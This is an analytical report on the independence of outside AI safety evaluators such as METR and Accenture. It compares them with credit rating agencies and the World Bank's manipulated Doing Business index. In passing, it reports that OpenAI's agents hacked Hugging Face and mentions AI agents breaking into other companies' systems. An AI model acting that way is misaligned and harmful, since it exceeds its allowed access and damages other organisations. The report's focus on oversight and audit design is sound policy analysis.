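METR discussed such pressures in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company could drop out without the public hearing of it, and working relationships could affect METR's judgement calls. Refusing payment doesn't remove this kind of dependence.

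### Ties to effective altruism and to AI companies

The argument over METR's position intensified in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company and named METR as an example. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics also pointed to the groups' ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long supported work on AI risk.

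Some of the ties are personal. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had finished. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

Gyges (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluding that it is not. Gyges argues that METR is not independent of Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants METR. The first objection relies partly on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had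 lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

The comparison fairly describes how far METR is from meeting an auditor's standard, but applying that standard now would exclude many of the people who can do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former company staff are well suited to evaluating models. The same difficulty arose with the Transparency Index when one of its lead authors took a job at Google.

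Ties to effective altruism would also be expected to make METR exaggerate the danger, while friendships with Anthropic's staff would be expected to make it lenient. The October review doesn't fit either bias well, since METR accepted the company's rating but rejected much of the case for it. But opposite biases could partly cancel out, so this is only weak evidence that METR is impartial.

The objection about staff is easier to check. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website, and six of its employees now work with Anthropic's systems. Teams of that size at six companies would need 36 people, not counting those who do the research that the evaluations depend on. The objection about authority also still stands, because the arrangement remains voluntary even though Anthropic improved METR's terms a month after Gyges wrote.

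### Who pays the evaluator

METR's funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

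Accenture, Anthropic's other large partner, has nearly the reverse problem. It is a consulting company with no particular place in the AI safety world, but Anthropic will pay it directly, much as borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two already run a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025.

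On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter proposing minimum standards for evaluators' independence. They wrote that evaluators should not be owned or governed by leading AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

METR appears to meet all three conditions. Accenture seems to fail the second because of the joint business group, and would still fail it if Anthropic stopped paying for the evaluations. The letter does not rule out payment, and a fixed fee would satisfy its third condition, but an evaluator on a fixed fee still has an interest in getting the contract renewed.

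Anthropic defends the payment on grounds of urgency and agrees that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also says there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Serious testing is expensive, and someone has to pay for it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have had to buy details of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

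### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy non-profit, wants to separate paying for an evaluation from choosing who does it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) sets out a plan for a federal body with these tasks:

- Oversee the firms that audit AI companies.
- Accredit auditors against minimum standards.
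- Fund the system through fees that companies choose to pay.
- Assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary.

The last of these changes is the most important. A company could no longer pick a lenient auditor, and auditors would have less reason to please companies that couldn't decide whether to rehire them. The fees would help new auditing firms enter the market, which might ease the shortage of staff. But companies would have to show their secrets to auditors they hadn't chosen, and each new auditor would need time to learn systems that an established team already understood.

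Because participation is voluntary, companies with the most to hide could stay out, and the fund would shrink if a large company left. Government oversight has risks too. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. It therefore prefers government supervision of private auditors to government testing, but a politically controlled clearinghouse could still favour auditors who suit the administration.

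Accreditation also needs agreement on what a competent audit is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has said that the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, though it values them for checking companies' claims. An early standard might reduce audits to a checklist of familiar tests and discourage better ones. A more modest standard could cover conflicts of interest, access and publication, where the lack of agreed rules has already caused disputes.

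The timing of audits is also unsettled. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Axios that release to the public is no longer "the important barrier for harm". Companies use powerful models internally before releasing them, so he and others want testing during training. If a clearinghouse assigned an auditor shortly before each release, the auditor would miss that period.

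The clearinghouse was still a proposal when the Federation published its plan on 28 September.

### Six companies and a deadline of 31 December

The day after the Federation's proposal, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's set of voluntary commitments on AI, and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

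The deadline lets people check whether each company has hired an auditor, but it doesn't set how much the auditor will see or publish, and the companies have considerable control over both. Henry Papadatos, who directs SaferAI, had already told Curi in September that voluntary transparency was good but insufficient, because it depends on the companies' goodwill.

The work could also vary widely. An auditor may check whether a company follows its own procedures, while an evaluator may try to find out whether a model is dangerous. A company with excellent records could pass a check of its procedures and learn little about its models. METR's October review was closer to an evaluation of whether a model is dangerous.

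Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors before they know all the standards the auditors may have to check them against.

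## How credit ratings and the Doing Business index gained and lost authority

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord, but several American states have begun to give such auditors official standing. Governments did the same for credit ratings in the twentieth century. The World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a company, gained its influence mostly from the bank's reputation. Both failed badly, but credit ratings kept most of their official role, while the World Bank ended its index.

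### How regulation gave credit ratings their authority

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. John Moody introduced the scale in 1909 to rate railroad bonds. At first, investors paid for ratings and governments ignored them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which proposes licensed private regulators for AI, describes how governments came to use ratings in regulation. In the 1930s they began to write ratings into banking rules, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds rated below BBB. In 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, tied the capital that brokers must hold to ratings from a short list of approved agencies. Insurance and pension rules then began to refer to the same list.

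After the agencies failed to foresee the fall in bond values that began in 1929, investors lost interest in ratings and the business stagnated for decades. The later rules made demand depend much less on whether investors found ratings useful, because a borrower who wanted to sell bonds to a bank or a pension fund needed a rating regardless. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy says these borrowers were buying a "regulatory license".

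Around 1970, the agencies also began charging issuers, the companies or banks that sell the debt, instead of investors. According to Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, they switched because investors could use ratings that others had paid for, which cut the agencies' income, and because issuers could supply information that was not public. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off when they depend on a company for access to its models.

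### What went wrong with mortgage securities

Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers. The bottom layers take the first losses, so the top layer can be much safer than the loans themselves. The top layer is less safe if the loans tend to fail together.

Take an invented pool of 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a top layer that loses money only if more than 20% of them default. If defaults are independent, about 50 loans will fail, give or take 14, and 200 failures are practically impossible. Now suppose that house prices fall nationwide in one case out of ten, and that 32% of the loans then default, compared with 2% otherwise. The average is still 5%:

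0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%

But the top layer now loses money one time in ten. A rater with data only from years of rising prices would see a 2% default rate and miss the danger.

Rating agency staff often knew of problems with the AAA grades, and pressure from issuers led to inflated ratings, according to internal documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *Credit firms rated mortgage-related securities high despite knowing flaws*. A US Senate subcommittee reached a similar conclusion in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Accurate ratings would have reduced the agencies' profits by discouraging buyers and slowing the market. Many buyers wanted high ratings too, because the law required them to hold highly rated assets.

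Issuers could also shop around for ratings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes banks that failed to get a AAA from one agency and went to another. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies would mistakenly give a AAA to one weak security in five. If their mistakes are independent, an issuer who asks all three gets at least one AAA for a weak security 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). A developer who tests many variants on Arena and publishes the best score benefits in the same way.

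Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. They downgraded a substantial number within a year, and by 2010 many AAA ratings had been cut to junk. Banker & Tradesman's *Panel Credit Raters Triggered Financial Crisis* quotes a Senate panel's view that the mass downgrades of July 2007 were, perhaps more than any other event, "the immediate trigger" for the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *FCIC Final Report Conclusions* call the collapse of the housing bubble the spark. The two accounts are compatible, since falling house prices caused the losses and inflated ratings had led cautious institutions to hold the securities. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* quotes the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, as saying that many regulators, including the SEC, had also wrongly assumed that AAA securities would stay easy to sell.

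### Reforms that left the agencies in place

Before the crisis, the agencies faced little legal risk when their ratings were wrong. The SEC had shielded them from lawsuits, and courts treated ratings as opinions protected by free speech. A 2006 law gave the SEC more oversight but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or rating methods.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed credit rating agencies' protection from lawsuits and created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC to review every approved agency at least once a year. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* describes the results as weak. The office's public report does not name agencies that break the rules, the office cannot bring enforcement cases itself, and the SEC has in effect restored much of the protection from lawsuits.

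Competition did not make the agencies stricter either. After errors forced S&P to withdraw some ratings and damaged its reputation, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its rivals. Ten agencies had SEC approval by 2020, but Moody's and S&P still dominated the market. According to Open Banker, the investment guidelines of many mutual funds, pension plans and insurers require a rating from one of these two, although no regulation does. *Rating reforms needed to tackle private credit's vulnerabilities* (Segram, 2026) raises the old concerns about who pays the agencies and how they manage the conflict of interest, this time in the newer private credit market.

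### What default records can and cannot show

Outsiders can test credit ratings by checking whether borrowers repay or default. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, uses default records to defend the model in which issuers pay for their own ratings. It found that mortgage securities with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years than those with higher ratings, even in the markets that the crisis hit hardest. It concludes that this model gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives.

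This finding shows that the agencies put the securities roughly in the right order, but not that the grades meant what buyers thought. Suppose buyers expect default rates of 0.5% for AAA, 5% for BBB and 25% for B, and the actual rates are 10%, 40% and 80%. The order is perfect, but a pension fund that bought only AAA securities has twenty times the defaults it expected. Rank correlations between AI ratings can likewise show that raters agree on which company is safest, but not that any company is safe enough.

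The default record for a new kind of security also comes late. Decades of data on railroad and company bonds revealed little about a new kind of mortgage security, and investors bought the securities before the defaults came in.

### How Doing Business turned questionnaires into ranks

According to the World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), about 60 staff and consultants produced the index. They sent questionnaires to respondents in 190 countries and turned the answers into 41 indicators on ten topics, such as starting a business and paying taxes. About 490,000 data points went into the scores each year. Each country received a score from 0 to 100 on each topic, and its overall score was the unweighted average of the ten.

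Governments cared a great deal about their Doing Business rank. The economist Justin Sandefur said in Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings* that the index drove policy conversations without necessarily reflecting the consensus of the Bank's own experts. Its defenders replied that the index was a useful snapshot of regulation and encouraged reform. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had expressed deep concern about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

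### The changes to four countries' data

In June 2020 members of the Doing Business team reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank paused the report that August and published corrections in December. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* and Swarajya's *World Bank Revises Down China's Ease of Doing Business 2018 Ranking* give the effects:

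| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank | Effect on the list of top improvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 | None reported |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 | Wrongly in first place |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 | None reported |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 | Wrongly missing from the top ten |

(Swarajya prints Saudi Arabia's two ranks in reverse, but it also gives India 63rd place in the published 2020 table.)

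The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how this had happened. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes the China case almost day by day. China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition but fell to 85th in the draft for 2018 because countries ranked near it had improved faster. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking, and the Bank was in sensitive negotiations with its member countries over a capital increase.

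Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have put China in 70th place. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected this for political reasons. She asked for a simulation that used only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but that method would have raised other countries too. A small group of team leaders then looked for data points they could change with some justification and found three, including one about a law on secured loans whose effect experts disputed. With these changes, China ranked 78th, the same as the year before.

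Machen and colleagues concluded that Georgieva and her adviser, Simeon Djankov, pressed for the changes, but found no evidence proving that Kim directly ordered improper ones. Djankov denied any role in revising the report. Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation* reports that Georgieva rejected the findings about her.

Three small edits were enough to move China seven places in the crowded middle of the table, where the OECD's tests of composites also found the largest movements. China's published score was 65.3, and Udayavani quotes the Bank's corrected figure of 64.5. Because the ten topics count equally, the overall difference of 0.8 points equals 8 points across the three edited topics, or an average of less than 3 points out of 100 on each.

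In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia overtook Jordan as the top improver after the team altered Saudi Arabia's data. The Bank had large contracts to advise Saudi Arabia, some on matters the index measured, and a better result would make the advice look effective. The change for the United Arab Emirates was a side effect, because its tax system was similar to Saudi Arabia's. Azerbaijan lost credit for three reforms because Djankov did not believe its government, although an internal check had confirmed most of its data. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He maintained that the new method was more accurate, and staff who thought the timing broke the rules could not cite a written rule against it.

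The World Bank's internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the Doing Business team. Nine reported pressure to manipulate data, and eight of them said they had done so. Over three editions, the team had made 112 changes after circulating the draft within the Bank, and senior management had not documented its approval of any of them. Nine of the changes lacked a sufficient written reason, and staff later reported these nine as irregularities. Some of the irregular changes had passed all three layers of the usual review.

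### The end of the index and its successor

On 16 September 2021 the World Bank released the investigation and ended Doing Business. World Bank (2021) gave the reason in its first sentence: "Trust in the research of the World Bank Group is vital." The Bank could end the index immediately because few rules depended on it, whereas laws and contracts required credit ratings, which kept them in use after a much more costly failure.

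The World Bank replaced Doing Business with Business Ready, whose first edition covered 50 economies in October 2024. It surveys both companies and experts, so it can compare the rules on paper with what businesses experience. It scores public services and regulation, and the Bank publishes the detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the results. The first edition gave separate scores for each topic and no overall ranking, which removed the single number that governments had lobbied over, though they still have reasons to care about the separate scores.

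### Where the comparison with AI ratings holds

AI safety ratings have no comparable official role yet. Mistral can sell its models as easily with an F from the Future of Life Institute as with an A. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems with a government's approval, may soon have more power. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 to designate such bodies, though developers need not use them. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028. Certification under Connecticut's pilot scheme would help a company in court. A favourable finding there would be valuable to the company even if it were wrong, much as a AAA rating was. Kalkar and colleagues want regulators and courts to treat these findings as evidence rather than verdicts, which would limit how much a wrong finding could help a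 company.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that developers who choose and pay their verifiers will recreate the conflict of interest that discredited the credit rating agencies. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) makes a similar comparison for evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue, and cites Meta's private testing on Arena. The argument fits auditors hired by the company they audit, such as Accenture at Anthropic. It fits company scorecards much less well, because companies do not pay for their grades in the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings or the Transparency Index.

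Doing Business is a closer parallel for ratings that companies do not pay for. Countries did not pay for their ranks either, but they financed the World Bank and bought its advice. SaferAI had a similar tie to G42 because it helped with the company's framework, though there is no sign that SaferAI changed a score as a favour.

Some AI raters also leave more room for hidden discretion than others. Someone could raise a company's grade in the AI Safety Index through small, defensible judgements, as World Bank staff did for China, and readers could not detect it from the published letter grades for each domain. At SaferAI, the same person would have to publish a reason beside each changed score. Machen and colleagues recommended that the Bank open its data to outside researchers so that such changes could be detected.

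The largest difference is in the outcomes available to test the ratings. If nine companies went three years without a catastrophe, and each of the 27 company-years counted as an independent trial, the yearly risk per company could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The best and worst companies would also have the same record, so nobody could use it to check a rater's ranking. Smaller incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, are more frequent and could provide a partial test. But outsiders often learn of them only if the company discloses them, so an open company could look worse than a secretive one.

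Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that someone loses money when an assessment is too generous. Insurers have covered risks with no loss history before, including satellite launches and nuclear reactors. He concedes that this works only for harms an insurer could afford. If an insurer has $10 billion and there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that costs $16 trillion, his figure for what COVID-19 cost the United States, the expected damage is $16 billion. But the insurer can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million. For such risks, Weil says, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore wants insurers to publish their assessments and be liable for false ones, and he would leave the most extreme risks under public oversight.
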